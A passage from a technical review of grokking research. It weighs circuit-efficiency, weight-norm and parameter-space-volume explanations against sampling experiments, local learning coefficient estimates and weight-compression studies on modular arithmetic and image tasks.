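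| Prieto and colleagues | StableMax | AdamW | No |
| Singh and colleagues | StableMax with a teacher | Adam | No |
| Kumar and colleagues | Squared error | Gradient descent | No |

StableMax doesn't meet the theorem's condition on the loss. With cross-entropy, the training example with the smallest lead comes to dominate the loss as the logits grow, so training raises that lead. Scaling up large logits under StableMax instead reduces the loss on every example by about the same factor, so no example comes to dominate. Some preference for efficiency should remain, because a more efficient network still has a lower loss at a given norm. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this preference, so Prieto and colleagues' most striking result supports the reply only weakly.

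Thilak and colleagues cite a proof that homogeneous networks trained with Adam still converge in direction to a maximum-margin solution, but the proof covers only versions of Adam without momentum. The runs in the table may also be too short for this asymptotic result to matter. While gradients are much larger than ε, Adam moves every parameter by about the same amount. This tends to limit the largest single parameter rather than the sum of squared parameters, so "efficient" could mean something slightly different for Adam.

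*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* reports a late loss of generalisation that is hard to reconcile with the reply. The network had no weight decay and its norm rose continuously, whereas the same network with a weight decay of 0.01 stayed on a stable plateau. If a growing margin had made the network generalise, it is not obvious why further training would reverse that. Rounding errors could be responsible, or the solution with the largest margin may not have been the one that generalised.

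Measuring γ throughout a run without weight decay would test the reply directly. If the reply is right, γ should rise as the network generalises, whatever happens to the norm. Measuring the raw lead isn't enough, because it also grows when the network only scales up its weights.

### Does volume explain the remaining cases?

Kumar and colleagues' result is the hardest to explain by circuit efficiency, but basin volume doesn't obviously explain it better. Full-batch training has no batch noise, and the distribution of starting weights doesn't explain why the network reaches a poor solution first.

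Large steps may push training towards wide regions. Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η. Kumar and colleagues used a learning rate of 100 for modular addition, so the limit was 0.02. Repeating the run with much smaller steps would show whether step size matters. If the network still grokked, neither circuit efficiency nor basin volume would explain it, and a change from lazy training to feature learning would be the better description.

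Noise can produce grokking under squared error. Lyu and colleagues describe a theorem about their network with weights u² − v², trained on a target that depends on few inputs. Without noise, the network fits the training data but fails on new examples. With random noise added to the training labels at every step, the network first reaches about the same bad solution. After on the order of 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate, it has moved noticeably along the zero-loss set towards flatter solutions, and with further training its test error falls to zero.

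This result is ambiguous evidence for volume, even though there is no weight decay and the loss isn't cross-entropy, because the flattest solution in this network is also the one with the smallest norm. The slope of the output is 2ux with respect to each u and −2vx with respect to each v. For inputs with an average square of 1, the total curvature on the zero-loss set is therefore 8 times the sum of u² + v², or 8‖θ‖². The theorem thus can't show whether flatness or small norm makes the network generalise.

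### Step size instead of norm

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) questions whether a small weight norm causes generalisation. Finding a generalising solution might instead allow the norm to fall. A smaller norm also makes each update larger relative to the weights, which raises the effective learning rate. In the paper's experiments, raising this rate could trigger grokking at a chosen point in training, and networks held at a fixed norm generalised quickly and consistently.

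The effective learning rate probably explains part of weight decay's effect on the timing of grokking, but not all of it. In Truong and colleagues' clamp experiments, the delay before grokking depended far more on the weight norm than on the learning rate. A larger step also doesn't explain why a network learns one algorithm rather than another. It can only speed up the effect of whatever bias the loss, the noise or the weight decay already creates.

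### When a different norm matters

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), Notsawo and colleagues studied problems where penalising the sum of squared parameters favours the wrong solution. In one, the task is to recover a list of coefficients, most of them zero, from fewer measurements than coefficients. They started with large coefficients and a weight decay of 10⁻⁵. The test error dropped abruptly as the norm fell, which looked like grokking, but the network hadn't found the true coefficients. Weight decay had shrunk all the coefficients without making more of them zero.

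In this problem, the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients only memorises the training data. Adding a penalty on the coefficients' absolute values can lead to the true coefficients, because it favours solutions with many zeros. With a weaker penalty, training takes longer but ends with a lower error. If weight decay is too strong relative to this penalty, the network gets stuck near the memorising solution.

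Notsawo and colleagues conclude that the Euclidean norm can't serve as an indicator of grokking. This is a fair objection to treating a falling norm as a sign of generalisation. It is less of a problem for Varma and colleagues' theory, which predicts that weight decay will favour memorisation whenever memorisation requires a smaller norm.

Measuring volume with a Gaussian fails on this problem for the same reason. If we draw the coefficients from a Gaussian centred at zero and keep only the lists that fit the measurements, those lists scatter around the one with the smallest sum of squares, and most are far from the sparse solution. To favour that solution, the weight decay explanation would need a norm that rewards zeros, and the volume explanation would need a starting distribution that makes zeros likely.

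## Sampling parameter space to measure volume

Claims about volume are hard to test on trained networks, because training may favour a solution for reasons other than its volume. Measuring volume directly requires sampling the parameter settings that fit the data without the bias that gradient descent may introduce. Researchers have done this for small image classifiers, with conflicting results, and one group has done it for networks that grok.

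### Guess and check

The simplest method is to draw parameters at random repeatedly and keep each network that gets every training example right. If M draws produce N networks that fit, N/M estimates the fraction of parameter space that fits the data. The average test accuracy of those N networks shows how well a typical solution generalises.

Chiang and colleagues called this procedure guess and check in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), and compared SGD with several training methods that don't use gradients. They found that generalisation didn't depend strongly on the method. Random networks and networks trained by SGD had similar test errors when they had similar losses, after an adjustment for the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues therefore proposed the zero-loss form of the volume hypothesis, in which the architecture is the main reason networks generalise and SGD is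 a secondary one.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this agreement to the starting weights. They used SGD and guess and check to produce 2,000 small convolutional networks each, all of which correctly classified 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess and check reached 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check barely changed.

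Large weights produce large logits, so the loss is tiny when the network first classifies all the training images correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD stops with the network's decision boundary close to the training images. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change a ReLU network's classifications.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already fitted the training images perfectly. SGD improved the test accuracy of nearly all of them, so the solutions it tends to reach must fill only a small part of the zero-loss set. The runs used cross-entropy without weight decay, and SGD ended with larger margins than random sampling. This resembles the drift towards larger margins that Lyu and Li proved, although Peleg and Hein measured margins relative to the network's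 sensitivity to its input, not its parameter norm.

Volume explained the effect of depth better than the effect of width. Adding layers made randomly sampled networks generalise worse, and networks trained with SGD generalised either worse or the same. Widening the network improved the SGD-trained networks but left the randomly sampled ones about as accurate as before.

The weakness of guess and check is the number of attempts it needs. Coin flips would label 16 images correctly once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 images once in about 4 billion. Random networks aren't exactly coin flips, but the number of attempts still grows exponentially with the number of examples. For half of the addition table modulo 67, independent guesses would succeed about once in 10^4,100 attempts.

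### Wang-Landau sampling

Wang-Landau sampling can find much rarer solutions. Physicists developed it in 2001 to count the states of a system at each energy, even when the counts differ by many orders of magnitude. Pakman and colleagues applied it to networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so that volume is just a count of settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The method estimates g with a random walk:

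1. Start with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q), and a factor f = e, or about 2.718.
2. Flip a few random weights and calculate the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise undo it.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by f, and add one to its number of visits.
5. Once the visits are roughly even across all pairs, reset the visit counts and replace f with its square root. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

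Step 3 keeps the walk from spending all its time among the most common settings. Suppose one pair of accuracies has 1,000 settings and another has only 1, and each proposal picks one of the 1,001 settings at random. From the common pair, the walk moves to the rare setting once in 1,001 steps. From the rare setting, nearly every proposal leads back, but the walk accepts only one in 1,000 of them if the estimates are right. It therefore spends equal time in both pairs. If an estimate is too low, the walk visits that pair too often, and step 4 raises the estimate.

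The result gives only ratios of volumes, which is enough to find the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data. The sampling still takes a lot of computation. Pakman and colleagues split the range of accuracies between several walks that occasionally exchanged networks, and their longest run took 645 hours. The walk also uses the test set at every step, so it can measure volume but is not a legitimate way to train a network.

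### Does dataset size settle the dispute?

The first results from these sampling methods favoured the volume explanation. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) used Wang-Landau sampling on a small network learning points arranged in spirals. Among networks with no training errors, those with the highest entropy (the logarithm of volume) had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2026) then found the same pattern in many classification and regression models with larger datasets. At low training loss, the most common test performance was similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. In one of their examples, the advantage disappeared in wide networks.

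Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues had used far more. So they measured volume at 30, 300 and 600 examples, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The table gives test accuracy for their base model, which has about 76,000 weights. The last column is the error rate of a typical random solution divided by the error rate of gradient descent.

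| Dataset | Training images | Random solution | Gradient descent | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

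The gap in accuracy shrinks as the dataset grows, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates on small datasets and the architecture matters more on large ones. They also found that the solutions cluster more tightly around the typical test accuracy on larger datasets.

This explains the conflict only in part. Gradient descent beat random sampling in every comparison, including at 600 examples, and the gap did not always shrink with more examples. In a deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 at 300 examples but rose to 12.6 at 600. Accuracy gaps also tend to shrink when both methods approach 100%. Gradient descent's advantage as measured by the ratio of errors grew between 30 and 600 examples in all three architectures on MNIST, but shrank in all three on Fashion-MNIST. The case for a regime where typical solutions match trained ones therefore still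 depends on Yang and colleagues' results.

Restricting the weights to +1 and −1 makes these networks unusual, but it helps in comparing the two explanations because every setting of the base model has exactly the same norm, about 276. The gap between random and trained networks therefore can't be due to a small norm or to a measure that favours small weights. Pakman and colleagues didn't measure the lead, so gradient descent could still have found networks with a larger one at that norm.

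### The entropy landscape of grokking

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) made the only direct measurement of volume in networks that grok. They trained Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer, which has about 215,000 parameters, on half of the 4,489 pairs (x, y) modulo 67. With AdamW, the network grokked x + y, grokked the harder x² + y after a longer delay, and never learned x³ + xy² + y.

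Transformer weights are continuous, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the random flips with a simulation in which the parameters move like particles. At each step, the sampler adds a small bump to its estimate of entropy at the network's current training loss and test accuracy. It then pushes the parameters towards values where the estimate is lower, and so away from places the network has already visited. Friction and random kicks keep the average speed constant. Because test accuracy changes in jumps, it gives no direction for the push, so they used a smooth version that increases with how far the right answer scores above the best wrong one.

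For x + y, the sampling took 60 million updates, at about 100 GPU-hours per million. The map shows entropy for each combination of training loss and test accuracy. AdamW followed an L-shaped path across the map, because training loss fell before test accuracy rose. Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy between the memorising networks and the generalising ones. At the same low training loss, the networks with the highest entropy had much higher test accuracy than the one AdamW was training, especially for x² + y. On the task AdamW never learned, the networks with the highest entropy didn't generalise either, although the sampler found some networks with about 20% test accuracy, where chance is 1.5%.

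These results are good evidence that most of the zero-loss set generalises on the two easier tasks, at least under the measure Zhang and colleagues used. They also show that AdamW doesn't reach solutions in proportion to their volume when it first fits the data, since the solutions it finds are in a region with much lower entropy.

Zhang and colleagues compare this to making glass. A liquid that cools too fast freezes into a disordered state, then slowly relaxes towards a more stable one. On this view, training lowers the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck memorising, and it escapes slowly because gradients are small at low loss.

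The glass analogy describes the delay but not what drives the escape. Molecules in a glass move because of heat, whereas these AdamW runs used the full training set at every step and so had no comparable noise. But they used a weight decay of 1, which can move a network along the zero-loss set without noise. We would therefore expect a landscape with no barrier if the efficiency explanation were right.

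### How the bounds define volume

Volume under a uniform measure can be infinite, so Zhang and colleagues limited the parameters in each layer to roughly the range that ordinary training reaches and weighted all values in that range equally.

Relative volume can depend heavily on the ranges chosen. If one solution leaves 1,000 more parameters free than another, doubling all the ranges multiplies its volume relative to the other's by 2^1,000, or about 10^301. Wider ranges therefore work like a larger σ in the Gaussian examples. The ranges also differ from the distribution of starting weights, so the map doesn't test whether the chance of ending in a basin matches the chance of starting there.

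Zhang and colleagues also repeated the sampling with the networks' norm fixed at 30, which largely removes grokking. At all three widths they tried, AdamW now stayed close to the highest-entropy networks, which still generalised slightly better. The advantage of high entropy was much smaller than before, and the sampler couldn't reach networks with severe memorisation.

This result is consistent with both the efficiency and the volume explanations. If a memorising circuit needs a larger norm than a generalising circuit to produce the same logits, it may not be able to reach a low loss at a norm of 30. Few memorising solutions would then remain for either volume or weight decay to select against.

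### Training by exploration

Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea in WanD, an optimiser that uses only the training loss. It estimates how much of parameter space lies at each loss and pushes the network away from losses it has already visited, with an extra push towards low loss. Among networks with the same loss, its random changes to the parameters should move them to where most of the volume is.

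WanD generalised on x + y modulo 67 after about 2,000 steps, roughly as fast as AdamW, but with almost no delay between fitting the training data and generalising. It used no weight decay, and the weight norm rose throughout training to about 175. This is strong evidence against the idea that generalising requires a small norm, and it shows that noisy exploration can replace weight decay.

The sampling result is weaker evidence against circuit efficiency. A norm of 175 across 215,000 parameters means a typical parameter size of 0.38, compared with 0.06 at a norm of 30. Random kicks enlarge idle parameters too, so the total norm is a poor measure of how much norm the generalising circuit needs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that entropy measures efficiency better than norm does, because an efficient solution leaves more parameters free. But only the norm needed for a given lead, not the number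 of free parameters, explains why weight decay would prefer a solution.

WanD is also sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable near generalisation. To stabilise it, Zhang and colleagues mixed it with AdamW in further runs and set the proportions according to test accuracy. Those runs used the test set during training, so their speed isn't comparable with AdamW's.

In a follow-up from the same group, *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler disturbance. They trained the transformer on x² + y modulo 67 and measured how far its parameters moved over windows of 20 epochs. This distance fell from about 1 to 0.01 as the network memorised, and eventually to about 0.0001. Copies of the network that received slightly different noise after memorisation continued along nearly the same path.

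Chan and colleagues then swapped the values of randomly chosen parameters within a layer whenever that layer's path became almost straight. They undid any swap that raised the training loss above its value at the start of training. With swaps and no weight decay, the network generalised after about 650 epochs, while AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1 took about 3,000. Adding fairly large random noise to the parameters gave a similar speed-up.

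Swapping values within a layer leaves its norm unchanged, so the swaps themselves can't favour generalisation by making the weights smaller. That fits an explanation based on random movement towards larger regions. However, a swap also raises the training loss, which restores gradients that had almost vanished. If memorising circuits are more fragile, swaps could damage them more than a partly built generalising circuit, which would then be closer to complete when the network began relearning the data. Swapping parameters at the same rate in networks that contain only one kind of circuit would show whether their fragility differs.

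### Is grokking a first-order transition?

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a first-order transition for networks trained with Langevin noise and weight decay until they reach equilibrium. Boiling water is a familiar example of a first-order transition. Liquid and vapour are separate minima of the free energy, and the stable state switches abruptly from one to the other when they become equally low.

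For modular addition, their analysis tracks how strongly each neuron's input weights contain a given frequency. When the noise is strong, this strength fluctuates around zero in every neuron. As the noise falls, a second minimum appears, at which the frequency is strong. Once the two minima are about equally low, some neurons sit in the new one and others remain in the old one, like droplets of water in vapour. For modulus 401 and 1,000 neurons, this mixed phase began at a noise variance of about 0.227 and ended at about 0.175, and the error fell by about 30% between those points. More data or a different width can cause the same change as less noise.

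Rubin and colleagues tested the theory by simulation on a different task, where the target was a linear function plus a small cubic term. In an ensemble of 200 networks, the cubic term appeared near the predicted noise level. The networks learned it from 3,000 examples, whereas the corresponding infinitely wide network would need about 500,000.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their entropy maps refute this account. They found no barrier between memorising and generalising networks, and the test accuracy with the highest entropy changed continuously as the training loss fell, whereas a first-order transition would require it to jump.

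But the two results can both be right. In the mixed phase, each neuron jumps from one minimum to the other, but the share of neurons that have jumped grows gradually, so the output of the whole network can change continuously. A true jump also exists only in the limit of very large systems, and Zhang and colleagues studied a single modulus. Rubin and colleagues' calculation for modular addition averages over the whole addition table. It therefore has no unseen pairs and no memorising phase, so it explains how features appear at equilibrium more than why a network generalises late.

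A map of volume by test accuracy could also hide a barrier. Suppose two large regions both contain networks with 50% test accuracy, but only a narrow channel connects them. The map would add up all the volume at 50% and show no dip, even though a network would rarely reach the channel. Zhang and colleagues got the same result when they used test loss instead of test accuracy, but test loss could hide such a channel too.

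Bi and colleagues consider test accuracy unsuitable for determining the type of transition because it doesn't measure the network's internal structure. Their own measure, the concentration of internal activity in five patterns, was inconclusive. At their two largest moduli, 307 and 397, a statistic of the variation between random starts turned negative, as it can in a first-order transition. But a first-order transition should also split the runs into two distinct groups near the threshold, and they found only one group.

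*How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2025) attributes the delay between memorising and generalising to an entropy barrier. In this theory, a network first moves directly to the zero-loss set, then wanders along it at random until it finds a large region that generalises. The distance covered by a random walk grows only as the square root of the number of steps, so if both stages cover similar distances, the number of steps in the second should be the square of the number in the first. This matches Power and colleagues' best-known run, which took about 1,000 steps to memorise and a million to generalise. It doesn't match Nanda and colleagues' run, which would have needed nearly 2 million epochs by this rule but generalised by epoch 14,000. That run also had no batch noise to drive a random walk.

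### Same accuracy, different networks

Test accuracy is also only an indirect measure of which algorithm a network has learned. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared two networks, both with a norm of 30, that got every unseen pair right on x + y modulo 67. One was trained with AdamW. The other came from the entropy sampler, which selected it from the networks with the highest entropy at its training loss.

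They then trained each network further on its original data plus 500 new examples with random inputs and answers, written in new symbols. Both networks memorised the new examples and kept fitting their old training data. Accuracy on the original unseen pairs fell to about 75% in the AdamW network but only to about 95% in the high-entropy one. The gap was smaller when the new examples resembled the old task. When they were addition modulo 37, the AdamW network kept about 97% accuracy and the high-entropy network kept nearly 100%.

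The query matrix, one of the weight matrices in the attention layer, had an effective rank of 2.2 in the AdamW network and 96.8 in the high-entropy one. Zhang, Chan and colleagues suggest that the high-entropy network has richer features, which act as a buffer when it learns something new.

The high rank may reflect random weights. A 128 × 128 matrix of independent random numbers would have an effective rank of about 103, close to that of the high-entropy network's query matrix. The high-entropy network may therefore contain an algorithm much like the AdamW-trained network's, plus idle weights that the sampler left at random values. Those weights would also give it spare capacity to store the new examples. The comparison has other weaknesses because it uses only one original network of each kind, and their training losses differed (about 0.37 for the high-entropy network and 0.14 for the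 AdamW-trained one).

Deleting the key frequencies from each network's logits, as Nanda and colleagues did, would show whether both use the trigonometric algorithm. A sampler could also replace test accuracy with restricted loss, which is the loss when only those frequencies are kept. The map would then show how much of parameter space contains networks that use a particular set of frequencies, which is closer to the volume of a circuit than anything these experiments have measured.

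## Local volume and degeneracy of trained networks

Researchers can test the volume explanation by measuring the size of the region around a single trained network instead of mapping entropy across parameter space. This takes little enough compute to do for a small language model, and they can repeat it during training to see whether the region grows when a network stops memorising and starts to generalise.

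### Measuring a region by its radii

Scherlis and Belrose define a network's neighbourhood by its behaviour. It contains every parameter setting that one can reach from the trained network in a straight line without changing the output probabilities by more than a set amount. They measure the change as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and they usually allow 0.01. The estimate has three steps:

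1. Choose a random direction in parameter space.
2. Search for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit.
3. Calculate r^N, where N is the number of parameters, and average it over many directions.

Multiplying this average by a known constant gives a volume. For Gaussian volume, they also weight each point along the line by the density of the starting distribution. The Gaussian volume is the probability that random starting weights would land in the neighbourhood. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability at one in 10^360,000,000.

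These estimates are almost always too low, because the power N makes a few very long directions dominate the true average, and a random sample misses them. Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 in half of them and 0.01 in the rest. A ball of the same volume would have a radius of 0.1, but a typical random line from the centre leaves the ellipsoid after a distance of about 0.014. The estimate would be about 10^849 times too small.

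Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by favouring directions in which Adam has recorded small gradients, then correcting for that choice. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most one in 10^m, so the larger of two estimates is nearly always the better one. Scherlis and Belrose don't know how far their best estimates fall below the true volume, so comparing two networks requires assuming that the shortfall is similar for both.

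### Networks trained to generalise badly

Scherlis and Belrose predicted that, among networks with low training loss, those that generalise badly would have smaller local volumes. They trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also trained a "poisoned" version, with an extra loss term that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fitted the training data, but it generalised worse and had a smaller local volume. The difference in volume appeared even when they measured the divergence on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

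For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed around step 30,000, when the poisoned network's losses on validation and poison images began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose think poisoning at first only slowed learning, and local volume tends to shrink as a network learns. Volume is therefore a poor guide to generalisation unless the networks being compared fit their training data about equally well.

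The experiment supports a link between bad generalisation and small volume, but it doesn't show that volume influences ordinary training, because the extra loss term pushed the poisoned network into its small region. A network that must get particular images wrong presumably has to store exceptions, which would require weights to be set more precisely and perhaps to be larger too.

### Norm and volume in one formula

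Scherlis and Belrose also express volume as a description length, which is the amount of information needed to specify a network just precisely enough to land in its neighbourhood A. If the starting weights are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, it is

description length = N log(√(2π)σ) + (average of ‖θ‖² over A)/(2σ²) − log vol(A)

where vol(A) is the ordinary, uniform volume. The first term is the same for every network with this architecture and starting distribution. The second is the norm penalty, and the third rewards tolerance to errors in the weights. (The full formula adds the cost of encoding the training data with the network's help, which is about equal for networks that fit the data equally well.)

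Widening A by 1% in every direction, with the average norm unchanged, shortens the description by about 0.01N. For the same reduction at fixed width, the average squared norm would have to fall by 0.02Nσ², which is 2% of the squared norm of a typical starting network. Small differences in width can therefore matter as much as small differences in norm. The probabilities that Scherlis and Belrose report depend on both width and norm, so the poisoned network's lower probability could come from a larger norm, a narrower region or both.

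### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Unlike these probabilities, the local learning coefficient λ leaves the norm out. To estimate it, researchers start Langevin dynamics at the trained network and add a pull back towards the starting point. The sampler visits settings with probability proportional to exp(−nβL), where L is the average loss on n examples and β is an inverse temperature. Since the volume with excess loss below ε grows roughly as ε^λ, the probability density of an excess loss ε is proportional to

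ε^(λ−1) × e^(−nβε)

The mean of this distribution is λ/(nβ), so

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

For example, with nβ = 30, an average rise of 0.5 in the loss gives λ = 15. If the loss barely changes in many directions, the noise moves the network mostly in those directions and the loss rises little.

Local volume may not detect this kind of degeneracy. When Scherlis and Belrose tightened the limit on the divergence, the estimated volume shrank with an exponent of N/2, as it would for a bowl with no free directions. Estimates of λ in neural networks are lower than N/2. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference comes from using the KL divergence or a Gaussian measure. The method itself could also be responsible, because a random line nearly always has some component in a direction that affects the divergence, so its length shrinks as the square root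 of the limit even if most other directions are free.

### The coefficient falls as networks grok

Cullen and colleagues tracked λ while networks grokked addition modulo 53. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons that square their input, using squared error on 40% of the addition table, and estimated λ from the training data alone. Averaged over 100 random starts, λ rose to a peak during the delay and then fell as test accuracy climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed.

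The Hessian trace, or total curvature, followed the same course as λ until the networks had generalised. It then began the late rise mentioned earlier, while λ kept falling until it levelled off. The two can diverge because making an already constrained direction steeper raises the trace but leaves λ unchanged.

Higher learning rates led to lower peaks in λ and a smaller gap between training and test accuracy over the run. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as training avoiding the more complex low-loss regions, but they stress that this interpretation isn't derived from singular learning theory. The efficiency explanation also predicts the fall in λ if the generalising circuit needs fewer independently set numbers than a lookup table. The fall therefore doesn't identify what caused the network to move to a region with lower λ.

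### What the closed formulas count

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ before and after the transition. With modulus p = 53, each neuron has 2p = 106 input weights and 53 output weights.

For the memorising phase, they assume that the input weights stay frozen at their random starting values and that only the output weights fit the data. There are 53 × 1,024 = 54,272 output weights, and each can add at most 1/2, so λ is at most 27,136. For the generalising phase, both layers count. Each neuron contributes 106 + 53 − 1 = 158 directions. They subtract one because multiplying a neuron's input weights by c and dividing its output weights by c² changes nothing. A generic solution that uses all 1,024 neurons then has

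λ = ½ × 1,024 × 158 = 80,896

The complexity figure for the generalising solution is about three times the one for the memorising solution, the opposite of what the theory requires, but the two figures aren't comparable. The memorising formula leaves out 108,544 input weights that real training can change, and a memorising network with both layers free could have a coefficient much higher than 27,136.

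The figure for the generalising solution may also be too high because it assumes that every neuron does something different. If the solution is equivalent to one with only K distinct neurons, the formula gives 79K, which is below 27,136 only if K is at most 343. To be below 2,782.5, their lower bound for the frozen-layer solution, K could be at most 35.

For this task, λ cannot be as high as 80,896. The network produces 53 outputs for each of about 1,124 training pairs, or about 59,600 numbers. Near an exact fit, the training loss depends on the parameters only through those numbers, so λ is at most half of that, about 29,800, at any smooth point of the zero-loss set. Even training on all 2,809 pairs would only raise the limit to about 74,400. The formula gives too high a value because it counts every quadratic function of the inputs as distinguishable, including products of two different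 values of the first number, which never occur together.

The measured values depend on the sampler's settings, so they don't settle whether generalising solutions are more degenerate. Cullen and colleagues rely only on comparisons made with the same settings. The fall they measured is therefore better evidence than the formulas that generalising solutions are more degenerate.

### One unit per memorised example

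Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) make a more direct comparison in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. (Vaintrob is the Dmitry in the discussion with Kaarel.) They trained some networks on modular addition and others with the same architecture on a random table. The table had no rule to learn, so those networks could only memorise it.

For the networks that learned addition, the estimated λ grew in proportion to the modulus p, at about 8p. For those that memorised, it grew roughly as p². Up to p = 25, the memorising networks' λ matched the number of training examples almost exactly, apart from a constant offset. Each memorised example therefore added about one unit to λ, while λ for the addition rule didn't depend on the number of examples.

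This is the pattern that Varma and colleagues proposed for parameter norm, and it also implies a critical dataset size. If both trends held at modulus 113, the generalising solution would have a λ of about 900, and a memorising solution would have the same λ at about 900 examples. Varma and colleagues' networks ungrokked at around 800 to 1,000 examples. I wouldn't put much weight on the match, because the estimate extrapolates from moduli of 53 or less to a different architecture, and Panickssery and Vaintrob's own theory gives a minimum of 4p, not 8p.

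The number of generalising circuits had little effect on the coefficient. At p = 53, runs learned between four and seven circular circuits, yet their coefficients were within about 10% of each other. Width also had less effect than in Cullen and colleagues' study, where λ grew in proportion to width. Panickssery and Vaintrob's largest network had more than three times as many parameters as their smallest, but its coefficient was only slightly higher. The two studies used different networks and sampler settings, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

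Panickssery and Vaintrob also tracked λ during training and reported that it reflected the switch to generalising. A reader of their post objected that λ rose while the training loss was still falling, which could by itself explain the rise. Their networks generalised early, so the switch overlapped with the fall in training loss. This objection applies less to Cullen and colleagues' result, because in their runs λ fell long after the networks had fitted the training data.

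### Compressing the weights

A network's compressed file size is another measure of how precisely its weights have to be set. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) rounded the weights of a trained transformer and replaced its weight matrices with low-rank ones where that saved space. They searched for the version that compressed best while keeping the training loss within 1 of its original value. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from compressing the raw weights.

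They applied this to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. With regularisation, the compressed size rose as the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Without it, the compressed size generally stayed high and the networks never generalised. A limit of 1 is generous, given that guessing gives a loss of 4.73, but the rise and fall also appeared with other limits.

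DeMoss and colleagues describe the information in one weight as log(R/δ), where R is the range of values the weight can take and δ is the precision to which it must be specified. Halving R reduces this information by the same amount as doubling δ. Scherlis and Belrose's formula has the same kind of trade-off. Weight decay reduces R, and adding noise to the weights during training increases δ.

DeMoss and colleagues argue that norm is a poor measure of complexity, since a network whose weights are all 10 is no more complex than one whose weights are all 1. This is a good objection to the raw norm, but not to the norm needed to give the correct answer a given lead over the others.

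Their results support the volume explanation less directly than they seem to. In the networks trained on addition and subtraction with ordinary weight decay, the fall in complexity didn't show up when the method used rounding alone. Tolerance to rounding is the part of the method most closely related to volume, so the fall in those networks probably came mainly from simpler weight matrices.

Weight decay can simplify matrices even after a network has generalised. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports measurements of an attention matrix in networks that learned a bracket-matching task. At the start, the matrix's two strongest components had sizes of 1.39 and 1.36. By step 20,000, in one run with weight decay, they were 1.24 and less than 0.001. The gap was still small when the networks grokked and grew mostly afterwards. Without decay, the two components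 stayed nearly equal.

### Separating degeneracy from norm

Weight decay is the main confound in these studies. DeMoss and colleagues used a weight decay of 1 in all their regularised networks, including those with their own regulariser. If decay shrinks the weight norm and the network becomes simpler at the same time, we can't tell from the timing which change matters.

The confound may be weaker in Cullen and colleagues' runs. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 10⁻⁵, so decoupled decay would remove less than 0.1% of each weight over 100,000 epochs. A weight penalty whose gradient passes through Adam could have a much larger effect, because Adam enlarges small gradients once the loss gradient has almost vanished. They also trained on batches of 128 examples, and the resulting noise could move a network towards more degenerate regions.

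Two studies have tried to change flatness directly. In one, *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) rewarded image classifiers for being sharp. Accuracy on unseen CIFAR-10 images stayed around 60% while the reward was in place, compared with about 78% in the best case. When they removed the reward at epoch 200, accuracy rose, much as in grokking. They conclude that flatness is necessary for generalisation.

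That conclusion seems too strong, since a network with 60% accuracy on ten classes has clearly generalised to some extent. The measure also multiplies the curvature by the size of the last layer's weights, so it doesn't separate flatness from norm. The reward works against the ordinary loss, because it is effective only while the network is uncertain of its answers, so it may have delayed generalisation by interfering with learning.

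Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, did the opposite and made networks flatter without weight decay, using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM takes a small step uphill in the loss, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This penalises solutions where the loss rises steeply nearby. Harwani trained one- and two-layer transformers with full batches on addition modulo 97 and 113, and counted a run as generalising if it passed 99% accuracy on unseen pairs.

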